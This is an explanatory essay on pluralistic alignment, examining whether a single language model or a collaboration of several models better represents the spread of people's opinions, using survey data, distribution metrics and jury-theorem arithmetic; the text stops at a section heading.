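# Can one language model represent many people's judgements, and do several models do it better?

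## What it means for a model to represent many views

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is and uses those probabilities to write its answers. Millions of people ask the same few models questions, many of which have no single correct answer. For example, in October 2022 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked American adults whether marijuana should be legal, and 59% wanted it legal for medical and recreational use, 30% for medical use only, and 10% not at all. If we round these figures to 60/30/10, a model that always answers "legal for both uses" would get full marks on a test that marks answers against the majority view, even though 40% of people would never get their own view from it.

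Research that tries to do better than this is called *pluralistic alignment*. A position paper by Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposes having several models work together instead of relying on one to represent everybody. Whether several models give more reliable answers is easily confused with whether they represent people better. The imaginary model above is perfectly consistent and always agrees with the majority, so it looks excellent on reliability, but it represents the public badly.

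### Disagreement that is not error

A *subjective task* is one on which informed people can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that taking the majority answer makes sense for a question such as "What is the capital of Italy?" but often does not for "Is this comment toxic?" Builders of machine-learning datasets have usually treated both kinds of question the same way. They have several people (annotators) label each item, keep the most common label as the "gold" label, and discard the rest. Plank proposed the term *human label variation* for plausible differences between labels, which excludes errors such as misclicks, and preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the differing views cannot all hold.

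*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) offers a rough test for telling noise from information when annotators disagree. Disagreement is noise if clearer instructions would remove it, and information worth keeping if annotators had to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer at all. The second kind seems common. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between model responses. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysts attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. In a dataset that *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines, annotators also differed in how often they used each label overall, which suggests that disagreement reflects lasting differences between people as well as ambiguous sentences. Xu and colleagues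 concede that it is still hard to tell error from variation in a particular case.

A population's *opinion distribution* is the share of its people who give each answer. A model's is the share of its answers that fall on each option. *Representativeness* is how closely a system matches the distribution, or range of views, of some population, so a claim of representativeness means little without a named population. *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (Cerda and Gramlich, 2026) reports a newer survey, from January 2026, in which the national split was 55/33/11. Liberal Democrats split 80/17/3 and conservative Republicans 38/43/19, so a model that matched the national figures exactly would match neither group.

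*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one favouring an option by 80 to 20 and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still gets the overall 50/50 split right, even though it is wrong about both groups.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things that people might mean by a pluralistic model.

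*Overton pluralism* means that one response sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. On marijuana, such a response would explain the arguments for full legalisation, for medical use only and for prohibition.

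*Steerable pluralism* means that the model faithfully takes whatever perspective the user requests. If asked to answer as someone who puts personal liberty above public health, it argues for full legalisation, and if asked to reverse those priorities, it consistently argues for restriction. Group labels are harder to follow faithfully. For example, there is no single faithful way to "answer as a conservative Republican" when 43% of that group favour medical use only and 38% favour both medical and recreational use.

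*Distributional pluralism* means that the model's answers are split among the options in the same proportions as a target population's answers. If 60% of the population would answer "legal for both uses", 30% "medical only" and 10% "illegal", a model asked a thousand times would give those answers about 600, 300 and 100 times. Researchers need this if they want the model to stand in for a population, for instance to pilot a survey.

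A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The model that splits its answers 600/300/100 matches the public as a whole, but each person who asks once sees one view, and one asker in ten sees only the case for prohibition. A model that always lays out all three views serves that asker better, but it never picks an option, so its answers cannot match survey results. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, observed a similar difference in real models. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 before and after its training as an assistant, sampling five responses per question. The earlier version mostly took one side, "yes" or "no". The assistant version presented both sides much more often, and its five responses were more alike. The models were small and are now old, and GPT-4 classified the stances. Still, some of the variety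 had moved into the individual responses, which complicates the common complaint that training an assistant simply destroys diversity.

None of the three is desirable everywhere, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of each. A badly drawn Overton window produces false balance, a broad steering label encourages stereotypes, and distributional pluralism repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

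Nor does a response become more pluralistic simply by containing more views. Let $O_H$ be the set of views that people in the reference population support, and $O_M$ the set that the model's response contains. Wu and Bodhwani pair two ratios:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

Coverage is the share of people's views that the response includes, and validity is the share of the response's views that people hold. On marijuana, with three views in $O_H$, a response that gives only "legal for both uses" has a coverage of 1/3 and a validity of 1. If a response lists all three views and adds two that nobody in the population holds, such as free distribution by the state and life imprisonment for possession, its coverage is 1 and its validity is 3/5. Developers need both measures because they could raise coverage alone by listing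 more views, whether or not anyone holds them, and validity alone by listing very few.

Both ratios depend on who drew up $O_H$ and on somebody's judgement about when two phrasings express the same view. None of the three options in Pew's question fits a respondent who would allow people to grow marijuana at home but ban its sale, so leaving this view out doesn't lower either ratio for a model.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

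For distributional pluralism the comparison is between two sets of percentages. The simplest measure is *total variation distance*. Take the difference between the two shares on each option, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

In the opening example, the public's shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model's are 1, 0 and 0, so the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4. This means that four in ten of the model's answers would have to change to another option for the two distributions to match. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

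Wu and Bodhwani warn that a small distance can hide a serious omission. Suppose one model answers 50/40/10 and another answers 60/40/0. Both are at distance 0.1 from the public, so the score doesn't show that the second model has left out the prohibitionists entirely.

*Jensen–Shannon distance*, also common in this literature, compares each of the two distributions with their option-by-option average. Kullback–Leibler divergence, an expected log-ratio of probabilities, measures how badly the average predicts each distribution, and the distance is the square root of the mean of the two results. Without the square root, the quantity is the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, and authors do not always make clear which one they report. The value also depends on the base of the logarithm. For the marijuana example, the distance is about 0.49 with base-2 logarithms and 0.40 with natural ones. Unlike Kullback–Leibler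 divergence, the distance always stays finite when a model gives an option zero probability, which models often do.

Researchers must also choose what to count as the model's distribution. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model what percentage of Americans would choose each option. The last method gives a *stated distribution*, which may be quite accurate even if the model's own answers never vary.

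### Where a model's answers come from

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so if writers answer a question in several ways, the model does best by reproducing the mix. Sorensen and colleagues take this as a reason to expect some distributional pluralism from a *base model*, which has only been pretrained. Such a model resembles the writers of its training text rather than American adults. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, called a *post-trained model*. Developers first train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on human comparisons between pairs of answers. They use these comparisons either directly (direct preference optimisation) or through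 a separate model that learns to predict which answer people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

Both steps of post-training push toward one answer. In supervised fine-tuning with a single target answer per question, the best possible score goes to a model that gives the target with certainty. The mathematics of preference training is less obvious. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result, in which the ideal trained model reweights the base model's answers:

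$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is larger when training holds the model less tightly to its starting point. Suppose the base model is equally likely to answer "both uses" and "medical only", and annotators prefer "both uses" by two to one, as a 60/30 split would suggest. In the usual reward model, the gap in reward is then the logarithm of 2, and after training the odds between the two answers are $2^\beta$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the model reproduces the annotators' ratio. With $\beta = 10$, the odds are 1,024 to 1, so the model almost never gives the minority answer, even though nobody decided that it should be dropped.

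That is the theoretical optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it. Dierking and colleagues trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each end of six cultural-value scales, such as individualism versus collectivism. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions after seeing only a small fraction of the data. More training also made them worse at taking the opposite side when explicitly instructed to, so they lost steerable pluralism too. The two failures are separate in principle, since a model can have a fixed default and still follow instructions to depart from it. The training signal was one-sided by design, so these experiments demonstrate a mechanism but give little evidence of how far it has gone in any commercial model.

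How much narrowing occurs depends heavily on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints for every stage, across 15 tasks. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. One line of models, trained on the worked reasoning of just two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at supervised fine-tuning alone. A line with broader data lost 38% at that stage and a further 23% at direct preference optimisation, and both lines finished with little more than a third of the original diversity. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%, but they did no better than the base model on creative writing. Variety of meaning across summaries and maths problems is also, at most, loosely related to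 variety of opinion.

A model's answers can concentrate on one option even where there is no majority to amplify. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how 15 pairs of base and post-trained models pick a number from 1 to 30. Several base models chose almost uniformly. In one pair, the base model's most likely choice was 17, with probability 0.178, while the post-trained model chose 15 with probability 0.993.

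A model that puts most of its probability on one answer suits questions with one correct answer, such as the capital of Italy, but can misrepresent people on questions where they disagree. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models reproduce human survey and experimental responses, finds that base models tend to be more accurate where people disagree and post-trained models where people agree.

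### Three things called "several models"

Proposals to use several models differ in what counts as a model. In the plainest sense, the models come from different developers, such as the OpenAI, Meta and Google models in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues. These can differ in everything from their pretraining text to the annotators used in post-training, but they don't necessarily.

The phrase can also mean one base model fine-tuned in several ways. The 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues compared all come from one base model. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1 toward opposite values. A *community model*, a small model fine-tuned on one community's texts to represent that community, is usually of this kind too. Models with the same base all lack whatever its pretraining left out, and differ only in their later training.

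In the loosest usage, a researcher prompts one model with several personas, such as a retired farmer or a student in Chicago. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) describes an "ensemble" for predicting survey responses that uses only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the model was asked 300 times per question to answer as an average American adult, its answers to each question barely varied, and the persona-based methods came closer to the real survey results. Personas can therefore help, but since only the prompts differ, this is not *multi-model collaboration* in the strict sense, where two or more models contribute to one output.

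Each persona may also barely vary its answer to a given question. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered 50 times for each of 100 pairings of persona and opinion question, and for 57 of those pairings it gave the same answer every time. When each persona's answers vary this little, most of the spread in the combined answers comes from the researcher's choice of which personas to include and how many people each one represents.

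## The argument that one model is not enough

The position paper by Shangbin Feng of the University of Washington and twelve co-authors makes the case for multi-model collaboration most directly. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, object to the race to build the single best large language model (LLM). They published the paper in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the argument is older: the preprint by Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) already contained nearly all of it in February 2025. It has three premises and a conclusion, although the paper doesn't number them:

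1. A single general-purpose model underrepresents the variety of the world's data, skills and people.
2. Developers cannot cheaply repair this by training that model further.
3. Several models working together can represent this variety better.
4. So researchers and developers should stop relying on one model and invest in collaboration between models.

The paper treats reliability and representation as one question. According to its abstract, "one LLM is not enough to produce a reliable output", and the remedy is to combine models that "better represent" data, skills and people. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence as it applies to people.

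### What one model leaves out

The complaint about data is that a model learns from a snapshot of the available text, which goes out of date and omits private documents. The snapshot contains more text in widely spoken languages than in small languages and dialects, and little about unwritten social norms.

As evidence about skills, Feng and colleagues cite leaderboards as they stood on 24 November 2024. Google's Gemini led Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o led HELM, a collection of question-answering and mathematics tests, and a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model InternLM led on a set of hard reasoning tasks. They conclude that "no single LLM is Pareto-optimal". The leaderboards support a slightly different claim, that no model beats all the others everywhere. A model that alone tops one leaderboard is Pareto-optimal, because no other model matches it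 on every leaderboard.

The published version still relies on these rankings, which were 20 months old by then and covered models that their developers have since replaced. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, cited newer internal data in which models' performance varied more and more between tasks such as coding, research and creative work. However, Perplexity was launching a product that depends on this being true. Newer leaderboards would also only update the claim about skills, because how well Gemini or GPT-4o follows instructions doesn't show whether either ever expresses the view of people who want marijuana banned.

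The complaint about people has two parts. The first is that models tend to adopt a Western cultural outlook, amplify the majority views in their training text and respond poorly to instructions about values. The second is that relying on one model means relying on one team of developers. Feng and colleagues describe these teams as increasingly alike, with many members who come from large technology companies and hold advanced degrees. They cite a US government report on diversity in the high-tech workforce, but it covers the whole sector, so it is indirect evidence about the few teams that build leading models. The point about teams would hold even if a model split its answers 60/30/10, exactly as the public does, because its users would still have had no say in how the developers trained it or what they will change next.

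### Why not improve the one model?

The reasons for the second premise differ between data, skills and people. For data, frequently retraining a very large model is expensive, and developers should not train on private text. The model can instead look up documents when it answers (retrieval), but it may not use what it finds. For skills, further training on a weak skill can damage abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

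Where the aim is to represent people, the main obstacle Feng and colleagues name is commercial. Developers could survey neglected communities and invite them to contribute, but companies have little incentive to do so unless it is profitable. They also give a technical reason, which is that models have already read diverse web text and still favour the majority, so more of it won't help. But developers could still change the annotators, the reward or how tightly post-training holds the model to its starting point, all of which affect how much its answers narrow. The second premise is therefore weakest for people, which is where the case for pluralism needs it most.

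In an appendix, Feng and colleagues respond to two alternative views. The first is that developers could patch a single model, either through retrieval or through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. They respond with the problems described above. They concede that a future model might represent everyone perfectly, but argue that collaboration is a more concrete and efficient plan, since it reuses existing models.

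On the second view, people could collaborate on one model. Communities would contribute training data, engineering teams would build separate parts, and users with different values would supply the preference judgements. The paper replies that open-source developers already routinely share finished models. It adds that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had more than two million models in October 2025, up from about 1.26 million in January. It also argues that the companies with enough money to run such a project have competitive reasons to keep their development closed.

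All three replies are about what is convenient or likely, and none shows that collaboration inside one model would represent people worse. There is some evidence that such collaboration would have an effect. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied who rated a model's answers, which rating scale they used and how training combined conflicting ratings, and each choice changed the resulting model.

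### Four levels of collaboration

Feng and colleagues sort collaboration methods into levels by what the models exchange. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, builds one system at each level, which makes the differences easier to see.

At the *API level*, named after the interface through which software sends questions to a model, the system chooses which model should answer. One example is a trained router, a language model that predicts from the question alone which model will answer best. To train it, developers run every model on practice questions and record which one gave the best answer to each. A variant called cascading sends the question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the answer looks poor.

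At the *text level*, models read each other's writing. In multi-agent debate, each model answers alone, then reads the other answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, the model that did best on a separate set of test questions summarises all the answers into one.

Methods that work at the *logit level* combine the models' probabilities for the next fragment of text before choosing it. Logit fusion, for example, averages the probabilities, picks a fragment from the averaged distribution and repeats. Other methods multiply the probabilities, which favours continuations that every model rates as likely. A view that only one model tends to produce is therefore less likely to appear than with averaging.

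At the *weight level*, developers combine the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The example, DARE-TIES, starts from several fine-tuned copies of one base model and randomly discards some of the changes that fine-tuning made to each. If the remaining changes raise a parameter in some copies and lower it in others, the method keeps only those in the dominant direction. It then merges the copies into a single model.

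In the published paper, Feng and colleagues rank the levels by the cost of producing an answer:

| Level | What developers need | Models that run for each answer | Cost rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ability to send questions to each model | All of them, usually several times | 1 (dearest) |
| Logit | Next-fragment probabilities and a shared vocabulary | All of them, at every step | 2 |
| API | Ability to send questions to each model | A router and one model, or several in turn | 3 |
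| Weight | The parameters and a shared architecture | One merged model | 4 (cheapest) |

This rule of thumb leaves out the cost of building the system, which is often higher at the weight level. Access requirements matter as much as cost. Companies that keep their models' parameters and probabilities private can take part only at the API and text levels, so combining their models to write a joint answer usually requires the most expensive method.

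Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of these methods with *MoCo*, a software library that includes 26 of them. They tested the methods on two groups of three small models, across question answering, mathematics, reasoning, safety, coding and instruction following. Collaboration beat the best single model in 61% of settings, but the simple methods described above did less well than that figure suggests. With three specialised copies of one model, the best copy alone averaged 0.549 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained router scored 0.552 and DARE-TIES 0.595, but having models revise their answers after reading the others' scored only 0.473, and logit fusion 0.450. More elaborate methods scored as high as 0.729. Collaboration can therefore help with skills, but a carelessly chosen method may do worse than the best single model. None of these tests compared a system's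 answers with a population's opinions.

### A mixture of models is also one distribution

If several models can be merged into one by combining their weights, it is hard to argue that one model is inherently not enough.

The same problem arises without any merging. Suppose a system picks model $i$ with probability $w_i$ and returns that model's answer. Its answers then follow the weighted mixture

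$$p_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y \mid x), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Take three community models, one that always answers "legal for both uses", one that always answers "medical only" and one that always answers "illegal". With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the system reproduces the public's 60/30/10 split. But a single model can also assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to those answers.

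It could learn to do so from the system's own output, just as a base model learns the mix of answers in its training text. If developers train a model $q$ on answers drawn from the mixture, its expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{mix}}}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right] = H(p_{\text{mix}}) + KL(p_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, q).$$

The first term, the entropy of the mixture, does not depend on $q$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when $q$ equals the mixture, so the ideal student matches the mixture exactly. This holds for debates and routers too, since any system that turns a question into an answer has some distribution over answers. In principle, then, one model can reproduce any pattern of answers that a group of models can produce. In practice, the student needs enough capacity and many sampled answers per question, and later post-training could narrow its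 range of answers again.

Feng's own later work supports the objection for skills. In the *Evolution Loop* experiments, Feng and colleagues trained individual models on the outputs of the collaborating group, a technique called distillation, and repeated the cycle up to three times. The individual models improved by 8.0% on average across 15 tasks. With DARE-TIES as the collaboration method, the individual models started at 72.2 on BLEnD, a test of cultural knowledge, and the merged model scored 73.0. After distillation, the individual models averaged 78.8, and each did better alone than the original merged model had.

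These experiments don't settle whether a single model can learn a group's spread of opinion. In the basic version, the training set had only one output per question, which is a poor way to teach a 60/30/10 split in opinion, and the tests did not measure whether the models reproduced such a split. The researchers also worried that training every model on the same outputs would make the models more alike, so in some runs they mixed in each model's own answers to preserve its specialisation.

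If one model could in principle do the same job, the case for using several has to rest on the practical matters of cost, incentives, modularity and control. Training a small model for one community costs much less than retraining a giant one, but running several models for every answer costs more than running one. That expense led Feng and colleagues to try distillation.

The point about incentives is stronger. A company may never find it profitable to serve a small community well, but collaboration would let someone else do it. Whoever runs the combined system must still agree to include their work.

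Modularity seems to me the best of the four reasons, because a single model does not easily provide it. A community could update its own model, keep private texts on its own computers, or withdraw, without anyone having to retrain the other models. Merging or distilling the models loses much of this, because a community cannot easily remove its contribution from shared parameters. Feng and colleagues admit that even modular systems lack clean boundaries, because changing a model's parameters for one purpose can have unpredictable effects elsewhere.

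It is less clear that using several models spreads control, because something still has to combine them. In the debate system above, one model, chosen for its test scores, writes the final summary and so determines which views are kept. Other systems use fixed weights. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system by Feng and others that combines community models, can weight them by each group's share of the population. But *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that Modular Pluralism assumes each model represents its group well, "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". Somebody also has to decide which groups get a model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pluralistic methods still define which perspectives are "in bounds". Collaboration can spread that power among more people, but only if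 the system's operators choose to share it.

### Do the models miss different people?

Even if every model leaves somebody out, it doesn't follow that several models together leave out fewer people. Let $M_i$ be the set of people whose views model $i$ never expresses. If the system simply passes on what its models say, it misses at least everyone in the overlap,

$$M_1 \cap M_2 \cap \dots \cap M_n.$$

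Suppose each of three models fails to represent the views of 30% of the population. If they all miss the same people, the group also misses 30%, and adding a fourth model that misses those people changes nothing. If their omissions were statistically independent, the group would miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. The actual share could be higher, because the summariser or router may drop a view that one of the models expressed.

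Feng and colleagues' explanation of models' biases suggests that different models share many of them. They attribute the biases partly to web text in which majority views dominate, and most developers train on web text. They also describe the teams behind leading models as similar to one another. If both claims are right, models from three leading companies should tend to fail to represent the same people, and asking all three would help little. The argument for using several models applies much better to community models, whose builders choose training texts because general models underrepresent them. How strongly models' errors are correlated has to be measured.

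There is evidence that variety among models improves a group's skills. In the *MoCo* experiments, Feng and colleagues compared groups of eight made up of one model repeated eight times, two models repeated four times each, four models repeated twice each, and eight different models. Performance rose steadily with the number of different models. On average, groups also solved 18.5% of the problems that none of their members could solve alone. This ability could be a drawback when the goal is to represent opinions, because a debate might produce a view that no member started with and that no real community may hold.

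Developers can also select models that complement each other. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that selects models by skill, cost and compatibility, on the grounds that keeping only those with the best average scores can discard useful specialists. A similar system for representing people's judgements would keep a model with mediocre scores if it expressed views that the others never do. Finding such a model would require survey data.

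Differences between models don't necessarily match differences between people, either. *Reflections and New Directions* cites research in which the choice of base model sometimes affected answers more than the demographic details in the prompt did. Switching models can therefore change an answer a great deal without bringing it closer to any particular group's judgement.

### Who can take part

The mixture objection does not apply to the part of the argument about participation. A single model could copy the answers of a hundred community models without giving the communities any part in building it. Feng and colleagues imagine a system in which everyone affected contributes models that suit their own needs, priorities and budgets, much as programmers contribute to open-source software.

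The count of two million shared models overstates how close this is. The figure probably covers every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image and speech models, and many entries are slight variations on the same few base models. It also counts files, which shows little about who made them or whether those people worked together. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, found that most collaboration after a model's release is indirect. People adopt the model, but few help to develop it. Interviewees also described geographical barriers. One, from the Chinese company Ant Group, said his team works on an internal copy because of China's firewall and uploads its updates to public sites afterwards.

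Feng and colleagues admit the more basic difficulty that most people don't know how to train a language model, especially in the communities that current models already neglect, so they won't benefit if they have to build their own. The researchers propose an automated agent to do this work. A user would describe in a few sentences what existing models get wrong, and the agent would collect data, train a new model, test it on synthetic examples and submit it for them.

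This would lower the barrier, but it would also return most of the decisions to whoever built the agent. If a general-purpose model writes the test examples, whether the new model passes depends on how the general-purpose model represents the community, which may be exactly what the user was complaining about. The community would also need a way to inspect the result and refuse it. *Reflections and New Directions* lists consent and data sovereignty (a community's authority over data about itself) among the unsolved problems of pluralistic alignment.

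### Products that query several models

Feng and colleagues also admit that industry has made little use of multi-model systems. They suggest that many methods need extra trained parts, such as routers, while developers usually share only the models. By the time the paper appeared in July 2026, two well-known companies had launched products that avoid the need for these parts by using ordinary models to compare or review one another's text.

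In February 2026, Perplexity introduced Model Council, which sends a question to three models at once and uses another model to combine their answers. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples. Its explanation for the product is similar to the position paper's argument that no single model is consistently best across research, coding, decision-making and creative work. The launch text on Product Hunt, *Model Council in Perplexity*, advertises a "higher-confidence answer" that shows where the models agree and conflict.

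Microsoft followed in March with two features for Researcher, the research assistant in its Copilot software. In Critique, Anthropic's Claude reviews a draft by an OpenAI model. Council gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the same question and, according to Microsoft, keeps each model's full report alongside a summary. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new AI features, reports that a judge model writes the summary, showing where the reports agree, where they differ and which insights are unique to one of them. Keeping the full reports helps pluralism, because a reader can still find a view that the summary omits.

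The published evidence for these products concerns quality. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) describes accuracy as the key benchmark for Microsoft's approach. Times of AI's *Microsoft Copilot Now Runs Claude and GPT Side by Side* reports that, in Microsoft's own evaluation, Critique beat Perplexity's system running Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.88% on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. The comparison is between two companies' products, so the second model may not account for the whole difference.

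Neither company appears to have published evidence on whether its product's answers represent the opinions of a named population. Showing where models agree could even mislead users on a subjective question. If all three models favour full legalisation, Model Council would report no conflict, even though 40% of the public disagrees.

Such tests are lacking partly because, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have no agreed way to evaluate multi-model systems and mostly reuse tests designed for single models. Wu and Bodhwani find that research on pluralism often confuses what a model should do, whose preferences it should reflect and what would count as success. A useful test of Model Council would have to specify all three, for example by checking how many of the views in a national survey each answer includes. It should also compare Model Council with one of its models asked three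 times, because otherwise any gain might come simply from asking more often.

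## When combining models can bring an answer closer to a population

Perplexity and Microsoft combine models to be right more often, which makes sense for factual questions. If two models name Canberra as the capital of Australia and a third names Sydney, a good combining rule discards Sydney. But if two models answer that marijuana should be legal for medical and recreational use and a third answers that it should be illegal, discarding the third answer may make the system's answers less like the public's. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) similarly distinguishes voting as a fair procedure from voting as a way to find an answer that was correct before anyone voted.

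### Finding a correct answer

The classic argument for asking many voters is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability $p$, above one half, of choosing the correct one. The voters are also independent, so learning that one was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd-numbered groups, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

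If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, 17 such voters raise that probability above 0.8, while voters who are right 55% of the time need a group of 71. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a big group settles close to each voter's probability of being right. Since that probability is above one half, the majority is almost certain to be correct.

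All of this assumes that the question has a correct answer, and the encyclopedia notes that judgements of taste may not have one. On such questions, the same arithmetic makes the combined answer less representative. Suppose 17 models answer independently, and each reproduces the public's 60/30/10 split perfectly. Each has a 60% chance of answering "legal for both uses", so that answer wins an outright majority more than 80% of the time. With hundreds of models it wins practically every time, and the panel's answer almost never reflects the 40% of the public who chose something else.

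Researchers can turn an opinion question into a factual one by asking models to estimate how answers are distributed in a population, because those estimates can be right or wrong. Averaging the estimates may give a result closer to the truth. However, the version of the jury theorem for numerical estimates requires each estimate to be correct on average. If every model overstates support for legalisation, their average will also be too high.

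### Why the voters must be independent

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the causes. Language models trained on much the same web text can also make the same mistakes, even if no model reads another's answer. In the extreme case, every voter follows the same signal, which is right with probability $p$. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out that the majority is then also right with probability $p$, however many voters there are.

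A standard model of the cases in between has an "opinion leader". Each voter copies the leader's answer with probability $\pi$ and otherwise decides alone. For language models, the leader could stand for a common source of training text. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is $\pi^2$. (A correlation of 0 means that the votes are unrelated, and 1 that they always agree.)

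Even a little copying can make the theorem's conclusion false. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the right answer only by deciding alone and deciding correctly, which happens with probability $0.6(1-\pi)$. This exceeds one half only if $\pi$ is below 1/6, so the correlation must be below 1/36, or about 0.03. Above that limit, the majority in a large group repeats the leader's errors, and the group's accuracy stays near 60%. The limit is higher when voters are more accurate, reaching about 0.2 if everyone is right 90% of the time.

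### Counting effective votes

Correlated voters still carry some information, and the number of *effective votes* expresses how much. Score each voter 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Assume that these scores all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $\varphi$. The variance of the average score of $k$ voters is then

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\varphi\right].$$

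The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the voters individually, and the second from the pairs. For $n$ independent voters the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

When the correlations differ between pairs, $\varphi$ is their mean. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to a panel of nine models with a mean correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. In the opinion-leader model, this correlation would mean that each judge copies a common source about 63% of the time.

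Adding more judges would barely help. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\varphi$, here about 2.56. A hundred judges with the same mean correlation would be worth only 2.52 votes, whereas nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.2 would be worth 3.46. Weighting the judges differently cannot solve the problem either. If all the judges have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation, equal weights are best. If the variances or correlations differ, better weights can reduce the errors peculiar to individual judges, but they cannot remove an error that every judge makes.

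Groups with the same number of effective votes can differ in how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews earlier work on the problem, notes that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Suppose three voters are each right half the time and every pair of votes is uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective votes. If the four equally likely outcomes are that nobody is right or that one of the three possible pairs is right, the majority is right 75% of the time. If the four outcomes are instead that all three voters are right or that one of the three is right alone, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

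The definition of an error also matters. Kohli marked the judges against the most common answer among 100 people, so a judge that gave a large minority's answer was marked wrong. Li, Yu and Li (2026) observe in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that if people split 60/30/10, this kind of scoring treats the second and third answers as the same error, although they depart from human opinion in different directions.

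### Matching a distribution

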